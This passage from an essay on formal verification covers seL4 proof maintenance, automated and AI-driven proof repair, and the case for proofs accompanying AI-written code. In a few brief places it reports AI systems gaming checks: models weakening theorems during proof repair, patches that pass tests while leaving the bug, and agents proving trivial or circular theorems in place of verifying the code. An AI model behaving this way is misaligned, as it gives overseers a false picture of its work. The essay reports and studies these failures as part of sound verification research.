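Studies of seL4 suggest another reason to divide proofs into parts. In *Productivity for proof engineering*, Staples, Jeffery and colleagues (2014) found across nine related projects that effort rose in proportion to the number of lines of proof. Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Measurement and Estimation* summarises a study of 15,018 lemmas, in which the length of a proof rose with the square of the size of the statement being proved. If both patterns hold, a statement twice as large takes about four times as much work to prove. Replacing a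 statement with two of half the size would therefore halve the work, not counting the extra proof that the two together imply the original.

### What changes to seL4 cost

The seL4 team has updated its proof continually since 2009 and kept unusually good records. Andronick, Jeffery and colleagues (2012), in *Large-scale formal verification in practice*, studied the project using its complete logs, meeting notes and version history. Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, report how much work several changes took, though some of the figures are rough estimates.

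| Change | Time to write | Time to update the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Small local optimisation | about a day | 2–3 days |
| New system call that combines existing ones | a day | about a week at most |
| Faster message passing | not reported | 5 person-months |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | several person-months | 1.5–2 person-years |
| Reply capabilities | not reported | about 1 person-year |

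Changes took little proof work if they did not alter the kernel's behaviour or if they added something that hardly interacted with the rest. The separate layers of the proof also helped. The faster message passing, for example, mainly affected the proof that the C code refines the executable specification. The security proofs are about the abstract specification, so many optimisations do not affect them at all.

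Changes took a lot of work if they broke invariants that the rest of the proof relied on. Adding reply capabilities to seL4 was one such change. In seL4, a capability is a token that gives a program the right to use something, such as a piece of memory. A reply capability lets a program answer a message once, and seL4 then deletes the capability. The existing proof relied on seL4 creating and deleting capabilities only under carefully controlled conditions, but seL4 now had to do both while passing messages. Some facts the team needed turned out to be false, so they had to write special-case proofs or change invariants and prove the changed invariants again for the whole kernel.

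Adding reply capabilities affected less than 5% of the code but took 17% of the original proof effort. The work on interrupts and memory changed 12% of the existing code and added another 37%, but took 32% of the earlier effort. Relative to the amount of code, reply capabilities took about five times as much effort. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis were right that the size of an edit is a poor guide to its consequences. But they also saw no reason to expect that verifying a modified program would be easier than verifying the original. For seL4 it was much easier, even in the worst of these cases.

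Paulson answers the 1979 objection briefly by saying that people tweak the existing proof. This describes the first two rows of the table well. It understates the year's work on reply capabilities, though the team kept most of the old proof.

The figures may make verification look better than it is, because the team chose which changes to make. In a message to the seL4 mailing list, Gerwin Klein (2015) wrote that the team tried to pick changes that suited seL4's existing design. New features sometimes stayed on an experimental branch for a long time, and outsiders who wanted a verified feature had to provide enough funding. Klein called predicting the cost of a new proof "a bit of a black art".

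Delays also affected performance. When the team verified the faster message passing, they found a few defects, and fixing them increased the time it took from 224 processor cycles to 259. Further work reduced this to 227, but their best unverified version took 188. Klein and colleagues saw no fundamental obstacle to verifying the 188-cycle version, only diminishing returns.

Verified code hardly ever needs bug fixes. But in the 1978 survey that Richard Hill cited in a letter about the 1979 paper, improvements users requested took more than twice as much time as fixing bugs. If that is typical, proofs save time on bug fixes but add to the larger job of making improvements.

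### Keeping a million lines of proof working

*Proof Robustness in the seL4 Verification* (Klein and Kolanski, 2021) reports that by 2021 the seL4 proof had grown from 200,000 lines to a million and covered three processor architectures. A server automatically rechecks the proofs when the code or the proofs change, and records which version of the proof applies to which version of the code. Klein and Kolanski credit much of the proof's durability to hiding details behind abstractions, but warn that a change that breaks an abstraction can take a lot of work. They give support for several processors at once as an example of a feature that is hard to hide this way.

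In *Challenges and Experiences in Managing Large-Scale Proofs*, Bourke, Daum and colleagues describe the work at an earlier stage, when the proof had about 390,000 lines and 22,000 lemmas that people had stated. No one person could understand all of it, and maintenance gradually became the main activity. Engineers sometimes proved a lemma that a colleague had already proved because they couldn't find the earlier one. Choosing a useful name for a lemma could take longer than proving it.

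Checking everything took eight hours, so the team built a cache that skipped a lemma's proof if nothing it depended on had changed. Even with the cache, reading the definitions and statements could take tens of minutes.

Proofs can also break when nobody has changed the program. A new version of the proof assistant may behave slightly differently, and an automated prover may fail to find a proof that it found before. *On the Impact of Formal Verification on Software Development* (Mugnier, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 14 experienced Dafny users and discusses how this brittleness affects maintenance.

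### Tools that repair proofs

Talia Ringer and colleagues have worked on repairing proofs automatically after one common kind of change, in which a programmer stores the same information in a different form. *Proof Repair across Type Equivalences* (2020) is the main early paper on this approach. Their Rocq tool, Pumpkin Pi, rewrites the old functions and proofs for the new form once it has a way to convert each form into the other without losing information.

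Some useful changes do not fit this pattern. For example, a program might switch from storing a queue as one list to storing it as two, with the back of the queue reversed so that adding an item is quick. The queue 1, 2, 3 could then be stored as [1, 2, 3] and [], or as [1] and [3, 2]. Converting from two lists to one and back may give a different pair, although the queue is the same. Viola, Fan and Ringer (2023), in *Proof Repair across Quotient Type Equivalences*, extended the method to cases like this, in which several stored forms count as equal.

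*Proof Repair and (Co)algebra Equivalences* (Kavvos and Ringer, 2026) describes mathematically which changes such tools can handle. The method is reliable for these changes because the old and new forms contain the same information. It would not have helped with reply capabilities, which added new behavior to seL4.

### Repairs by language models

Language models are not restricted to one kind of change. But some repairs are so simple that they need neither a model nor an expert. *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?* (2026) tested proofs after refactoring, which means reorganising a program without changing what it does. Suppose a programmer moves part of a function called price into a helper function called withTax. A proof step that tells Lean to simplify using the definition of price may now fail, because Lean does not know that it should also use the definition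 of withTax. Adding one name repairs it:

```
simp [price]            -- before
simp [price, withTax]   -- after
```

Of 142 failures caused by changes in program structure, 139 were suitable for a fixed edit of this kind, and the edit repaired 109 of them. The median repair changed two tokens on one line. The edit repaired 51 of 54 reference proofs and 58 of 85 proofs by language models, so the models' proofs were harder to repair in this way. These rates cover only failures that suited the edit, so they don't show how often proof repair succeeds in general.

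Harder repairs need new reasoning. An earlier system, Sisyphus, automated most of the work but left a person to fill in key parts of the proof. *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (2026) describes ACDC, which finds and repairs bugs in a compiler called Axon and updates the correctness proofs without a person's help. The paper reports no known earlier work in which an automatic repair to code triggered an automatic update of the code's proofs. Don Syme's Lean Squad also uses AI agents in this way and runs continuously on a repository.

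Aria's results suggest how far a model could go by replacing old proofs instead of repairing them. It replaced all the deleted proofs in the core of Iris, averaging just over five minutes each. A team with such a tool might not care whether a proof transfers to a modified program, because it could generate another. But Aria started with correct definitions and true lemmas. After the change to reply capabilities, some of the facts that seL4's team wanted to use were false, and somebody had to find true replacements.

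### What stays expensive when proofs are cheap

A model that repairs proofs can cheat in the ways Aria had to block, such as by weakening the theorem. *CAPRI* (2026) guards against this in Isabelle with a repair contract, a file that lists which text the model may edit and which it must leave alone. Isabelle checks the proof, and a separate program checks that the model followed the contract. The paper tests this on twelve tasks.

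Small edits that people approve one at a time can gradually change what a project proves. *Contract-Aware Rescue of a Drifted Isabelle Development* (2026) calls this theory drift. It follows one project in which ChatGPT helped look for proofs about a two-tank system. The project's history contains 23 stable states of the proof and 36 different broken ones.

A repair contract works well if only the code has changed. It cannot help if a website's owners want to number its pages from 1, because the old theorem is false for the new program. A model could prove either version, but the owners have to decide which one they want, and somebody has to write that decision into the specification. The same difficulty arises when ACDC repairs Axon's operational semantics, the formal description of what programs in the language do, because the semantics is part of what the correctness theorem means.

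People also often revise specifications in the middle of a proof. Jain and colleagues cite a month-long study of Coq users in which more than 75% of proof attempts required rewriting the initial definitions or specifications. The seL4 team had to make its abstract specification deterministic, so that it allowed only one result where it had previously allowed several. The C code hardly changed, but revising the specification and repairing the proofs took 18.5 person-months. Language models could probably reduce the repair work a great deal, but they would help less with deciding what the specification should require.

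Checking could take up a larger share of the total time. If an agent changed a definition on which everything depended and needed 30 attempts to get it right, eight-hour checks would add up to ten days. Faster computers and better caches help. Independent checkers can recheck an exported proof of the Riemann hypothesis in minutes, but somebody first has to run the source files to export it. Modular specifications still matter because they limit how much the computer has to recheck.

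Proofs written by language models can also become too large for people to maintain. The seL4 team could repair its proof by hand because different members understood different parts of it. Nobody is likely to repair the 630,000-line proof about cJSON's parser that way. That proof is about compiled code, so a new compiler version could change the instructions and require a new theorem even if the C code stayed the same. Much of the old proof might still be useful, but its maintainers will need a language model to find out. If nobody pays for that work, the proof will remain valid only for a version of cJSON that fewer and fewer people use.

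## Should code written by AI come with proofs?

The last of the 1979 objections was that a program can meet its specification and still be unreliable. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis wanted programmers to pursue reliability as other engineers do, by reusing designs that have lasted and by reading one another's work. Code that a language model has just written has no history of use, and often nobody has read it. Some people therefore think the model should have to supply a proof with the code.

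### More code than people can review

In early 2026 Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, wrote in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* that AI generated 25–30% of new code at Google and Microsoft. At StrongDM, a security-software company, nobody on the AI team writes or reviews code, according to Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* Its members design specifications, choose test scenarios and watch the scores.

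De Moura also mentions a 100,000-line C compiler that a group of AI agents wrote for Anthropic in two weeks for under $20,000. Nobody verified it. A reviewer who read 300 lines an hour, forty hours a week, would need about eight weeks to get through it once.

Meanwhile, AI has made bugs much easier to find. Claude Mythos and other models helped Mozilla fix 423 security bugs in Firefox in one month of 2026, more than it had fixed in the previous 15 months. Galois' *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that this should worry people, because attackers can use the same models and need only one exploitable bug, while defenders need to find them all. Galois sells formal verification, but the arithmetic supports its argument. Suppose defenders have fixed 90% of the bugs in a program, and an attacker's search would have found 20 of the original bugs at random. The chance that defenders have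 already fixed all 20 is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%.

This assumes that the two searches are unrelated. If attackers and defenders found mostly the same bugs, defenders would do better. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compared two tools that Google runs on V8, the part of Chrome that executes JavaScript. Between April and September 2026, a system based on a language model found 45 vulnerabilities and a specialised fuzzer found 37. The overlap was only 25%, though further experiments put it nearer 60%. Either way, an attacker with a different tool would find many bugs that the defender had missed.

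Bugs also have to be fixed once they are found, and ProPublica's *Anthropic's New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever* (2026) reports that Microsoft was struggling to fix its bugs as fast as AI found them. AI can write the fixes too, but in *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had two leading models patch six complicated vulnerabilities and found a low rate of complete repairs. The models often blocked only some of the routes to the bug, or added code that passed the tests but left the cause in place. Requiring a proof would expose such a patch, because the theorem that no input makes the program write outside its memory is false if even one route remains open.

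Arguments like these had already led the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann to predict in December 2025 that AI would bring formal verification into the mainstream (Kleppmann 2025, *Prediction*). He expected proofs to become much cheaper, and people to want them so that they could stop reviewing AI-generated code. A strict checker would also make up for the models' unreliability. Kleppmann thought programmers would eventually ignore AI-written code as they ignore the machine code a compiler produces, a comparison Maurer had made in 1979.

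A year later, Kleppmann's prediction about cost looks good. He expected full automation of proof writing within a few years, and Aria has since proved thousands of expert-level lemmas unaided. He was too confident about proof checkers, which he described as small, verified programs. Lean's official kernel had not been verified, and in July 2026 it accepted a false proof. He also expected culture to become the main obstacle, and most programming teams have not changed how they work.

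### Letting agents optimise verified code

A proof can let an agent take risks that a careful programmer would avoid. After agents wrote lean-zip and proved that decompression restores the original file, they kept changing the program to make it faster. Lorica says that Lean rechecked the theorem after each change, and a change that broke the proof could not go in until the proof worked again. Benchmarks then measured whether the program had improved. In one benchmark, lean-zip compressed 212 MB of test files in 4.57 seconds, while a program written in Rust took 5.77 seconds. Other highly optimised libraries were still faster, and lean-zip used more memory.

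The agents needed both the theorem and the benchmarks. A program that loses data, like the database that stopped storing anything, could score well on a benchmark that measures only speed. A program that doesn't compress anything would still satisfy the theorem, so the benchmarks have to measure output size as well as speed.

De Moura hopes to extend this to a verified software stack, which Lorica (2026) discusses in *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*. Most programs rely on the same cryptography, compression libraries, parsers and compilers. If each of these had a proof, an agent writing a new program could rely on their contracts and would need to get only its own part right. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis also wanted programmers to build on shared general components, but they expected heavy use, rather than proofs, to make these reliable. The part an agent writes for one customer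 would usually be the hardest to specify, and proofs of the shared components would not show that it was right.

### What testing does better

Some requirements are hard to state as theorems, such as that a website is pleasant to use or that a billing program follows rules the company will change next month. Speed is also hard to prove, because it depends on which data the processor has in its cache and how well it predicts the next instruction. No available model is detailed enough to predict exactly how long a large program will take on a particular chip, but a developer can find out in minutes by running it.

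Because a test runs on the real machine, it can also reveal that an assumption is false. Claude found the overflow in Lean's runtime system by testing, although the proofs about lean-zip had assumed that the runtime was correct. Failed tests are also easier to interpret than failed proof attempts. When a prover fails, either the theorem is false or the prover has missed a proof, and days of searching may not determine which. A test that finds a counterexample shows that the theorem is false.

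Testers can even use the same kind of general statement that a prover would. In property-based testing, a programmer states a property that should always hold, and a tool generates inputs to try to break it. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, in *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, built an agent that reads a library, works out what should be true of it and writes such tests. NumPy, a widely used mathematics library, has a function that draws random numbers from the Wald distribution, which contains only positive numbers. The agent tested whether every result was positive and found that some were negative. Rounding errors caused the bug, and NumPy's maintainers accepted a fix. Proving that the results are positive would have required an exact account of how the computer rounds at each step, whereas the test took a few lines.

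The agent reported 984 possible bugs. Maaz and colleagues reviewed 50 of them and judged 56% to be real. In one mistaken report, the agent flagged a function that calculates the date of Easter because it sometimes returned a day other than Sunday. The maintainers replied that this was intended, because the function supports more than one calendar. Someone trying to prove that the function always returns a Sunday would also have had to ask them whether this behavior was intended.

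Unwritten rules like this make some of the most troublesome bugs hard to detect. A logic bug occurs when software breaks a rule it should follow, such as when a shop's website accepts the same voucher twice. The program seldom crashes, so ordinary fuzzing misses the bug, and a proof that the program never crashes does not rule it out. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compared four ways of using language models to find logic bugs, and the simplest methods worked best. This is encouraging for teams without a specification, since they can start looking immediately, but finding some bugs does not show that none remain.

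A team can also combine tests and proofs. It can write a simple, slow version of a program and prove theorems about it, then run it alongside the fast version on millions of random inputs and investigate any difference. Amazon does this for Cedar, a language for writing rules about who may use what. Tolmach and Klaus point out that AI makes formal models worth building for this purpose even if nobody completes a proof.

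### Asking an agent for a proof is not enough

In *agentic testing* (2026), the blogger Dan Luu tested whether telling agents to use formal methods helps. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol had to write a Rust program for Zstd, a compression format, from its published standard. Some received no further instructions, and others were also given a short instruction such as "Use Lean 4" or "Use property-based testing". Luu tried 26 versions of the prompt, ran each 80 times at each of two effort levels, and scored the programs with tests the agents could not see.

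The agents with no further instructions did well above average. Those told to use Verus or Lean mostly proved easy facts about arithmetic rather than facts about the parts of the program likely to contain bugs. The Verus agents did not verify the actual code. One of their theorems assumed that three numbers lay between 0 and a certain limit, then concluded the same thing.

Which bugs a proof rules out depends on the theorem. For example, Zstd stores some data in reverse order, and agents often forgot to reverse it. They missed the mistake because their test data read the same in both directions. A theorem like lean-zip's might not have ruled it out either, because if the compressor and the decompressor both forget to reverse the data, decompression still restores the original file, but no other Zstd program can read the compressed version. To rule out the bug, somebody has to ask for a proof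 that the program follows the Zstd standard.

In *Test and verification technique effectiveness with GPT-6 Astra*, Luu repeated the Zstd task with a later model. Over 99% of the programs passed every test, up from about 63% with the earlier model, and the cost per program fell from $3.50 to about $1. Luu then set a much harder task, writing a version of the document converter Pandoc. This time many techniques seemed to work better than no instructions, and agents told to use ACL2, a theorem prover, did well. Luu ran each prompt only 25 times, however, and warned that the ranking could be due to chance.

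The Zstd result also weakens the case for proofs a little. If models write correct code more often, proofs prevent fewer bugs.

### Do proofs make people careless?

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis described a "Titanic effect", in which designers who trust a proof leave out safeguards, making any failure worse. Their example was the programming language Euclid, whose designers made no special provision for errors in a running program. Many languages let a program respond to an error such as a division by zero with code that limits the damage. A faulty chip could cause such an error even in a verified Euclid program, and the program would have no good way to recover.

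A modern example comes from jxl-rs, Google's Rust software for the JPEG XL image format. Rust normally checks every array access as the program runs and stops the program if the position is outside the array. One access in jxl-rs skips this check. De Moura's slides *Lean* report that Jonathan Protzenko used Lean to prove that the position is always inside the array. The proof replaces the check, as Euclid's designers had intended proofs to do. If the proof rests on a wrong assumption, the program may read the wrong memory instead of stopping. But programmers also skip such checks for speed without a proof, which is worse.

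Otherwise, the evidence for the Titanic effect is thin. The seL4 team still tests its kernel, including the verified code. In Luu's Zstd experiment, agents using Verus and agents with no instructions each tested one difficult feature in 89 of 160 runs, but the Verus agents' tests were more often bad. This is weak evidence for the Titanic effect, because agents told to write their tests first had a similar problem without any proofs, and Luu thought it might be a coincidence. Nobody seems to have measured whether verified systems fail less often but more severely, which would follow from De Millo, Lipton and Perlis's argument.

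Teams also drop safeguards when they have no proofs. StrongDM's engineers, for example, stopped reviewing code and relied on tests alone. A proof makes that decision safer for a team that would have stopped reviewing anyway. Relying on a proof is riskier for a team that would otherwise have kept reviewing, because a reviewer may notice a missing requirement that a proof checker cannot detect. Kleppmann's proposal to skip review therefore works only if people spend some of the saved time reading the specification.

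### When does a proof pay for itself?

Kleppmann's explanation for the rarity of verification was that for most systems, bugs cost less than the proofs that would prevent them. This can be put as a formula. Suppose a program has N lines and will be in use for five years. Let p be the chance of a serious failure each year, L the loss from one failure, and s the share of failures that a proof would prevent and testing would not. On average, the proof saves 5pLs. If it costs c per line to begin with, and updating it costs a fraction u of that each year, the total cost is cN(1 + 5u). The proof pays for itself if

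c < 5pLs / (N(1 + 5u))

The table applies this to three imaginary programs of 10,000 lines each. All the figures are invented.

| Program | p | L | s | u | Highest price per line worth paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image decoder on millions of phones | 10% | $50 million | 80% | 10% | $1,333 |
| Transfers between bank accounts | 20% | $1 million | 60% | 10% | $40 |
| Billing rules that change every month | 50% | $200,000 | 20% | 50% | $2.86 |

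seL4 cost about $700 a line. At that price, only the decoder is worth proving. If language models reduced the price to $5, the transfer program would be worth proving too, but the billing program still would not. Most of its failures come from misunderstood rules, which a proof would not reveal, and every change to the rules means more work on the proof.

Better testing lowers the value of a proof, and better attackers raise it. If fuzzing prevented half of the decoder failures that the proof would prevent, s would fall to 40% and the highest worthwhile price to $667, just below what seL4 cost. If AI also doubled the yearly chance of a serious failure, that price would return to $1,333.

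Whether a proof is worth its price also depends on who pays. The decoder's maintainers might bear only $100,000 of the $50 million loss, so a proof is worth at most $2.67 a line to them. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* identifies this as a free-rider problem for widely used open-source software, because everyone gains from a proof but no single organisation has much reason to pay for it. Charities, governments or large companies could pay, as Anthropic and Theorem did for the 123 libraries.

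The same essay warns that the effort per line may rise with the size of the program. Some evidence from seL4 suggests that total proof effort grows with the square of the amount of code. A program ten times the size of seL4 would then take a hundred times the effort, or about 2,000 person-years. If AI made people a hundred times more productive, they could verify a program only ten times as large with the same effort. For Linux, with about 40 million lines, the rule gives 128 million person-years, even starting from the seL4 team's lower estimate of 8 person-years for a second kernel.

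That figure is too pessimistic, because it is calculated as if Linux were one indivisible program. Ten separate programs the size of seL4 would take only ten times the effort, and most large systems fall between these two cases. The essay also predicted that AI would speed up verification by only three to ten times over the next few years. The agent that worked on CertiRocq already produced about fifteen times as many lines of proof per working hour as the seL4 team.

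### Who was using such proofs in 2026?

Most of the adopters worked on cryptography. Microsoft researchers were verifying parts of SymCrypt, the company's cryptographic library. AI wrote some of the proofs, and experts were responsible for the important specifications. De Moura's slides quote Son Ho, who works on the project: "We are verifying code faster than we can write it." The researchers used Aeneas, a tool that translates Rust code into Lean functions. Rust strictly limits when two names can refer to the same place in memory, so Aeneas largely avoids the problem that troubled earlier verifiers, in which changing x also changes y.

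The Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain, has a similar project. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026) describe how they translated Rust cryptography from production software into Lean, took the specifications from existing libraries, and had two commercial AI provers complete the proofs. Lean FRO (2026), the non-profit that develops Lean, is working with the messaging service Signal and the Beneficial AI Foundation on Signal Shot, an attempt to verify Signal's protocol and its Rust code. Lean FRO itself calls the project a moonshot.

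These accounts come mostly from people who develop Lean or sell verification, and none of the projects involves ordinary business software. The projects fit the calculation above, since cryptographic code has short specifications and a mistake in it can harm millions of people.

Verified code may attract few users even if it is free. Researchers spent ten years developing miTLS, a verified program for encrypting internet connections, but most people still use the unverified OpenSSL. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* explains that programmers would have to rewrite their applications to use miTLS because its functions differ from OpenSSL's. Language models could do much of that rewriting, but someone at each company would still have to decide that the change was worth making.

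### Proofs about AI systems

Some researchers want proofs about what AI systems do, as well as about the code they write. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose combining a mathematical model of how an AI system's actions affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system stays within the specification, or bounds the probability that it does. Ordinary program verification can supply part of this. For example, one can prove that the software confining an agent never lets it open certain files, without understanding the language model inside the agent. Proving that the agent's advice will not hurt anyone is much harder, because it would require a formal definition of harm and an accurate model of everyone who might follow the advice. Andrew Dickson (2024) similarly argues in *Limitations on Formal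 Verification for AI Safety* that nobody can model the physical world in enough detail to prove strong guarantees against the most serious dangers. Dalrymple and colleagues accept probabilities in place of certainties, but a calculated probability is also reliable only if the model of the world behind it is accurate. Barwise raised the same difficulty about air traffic control in 1989.
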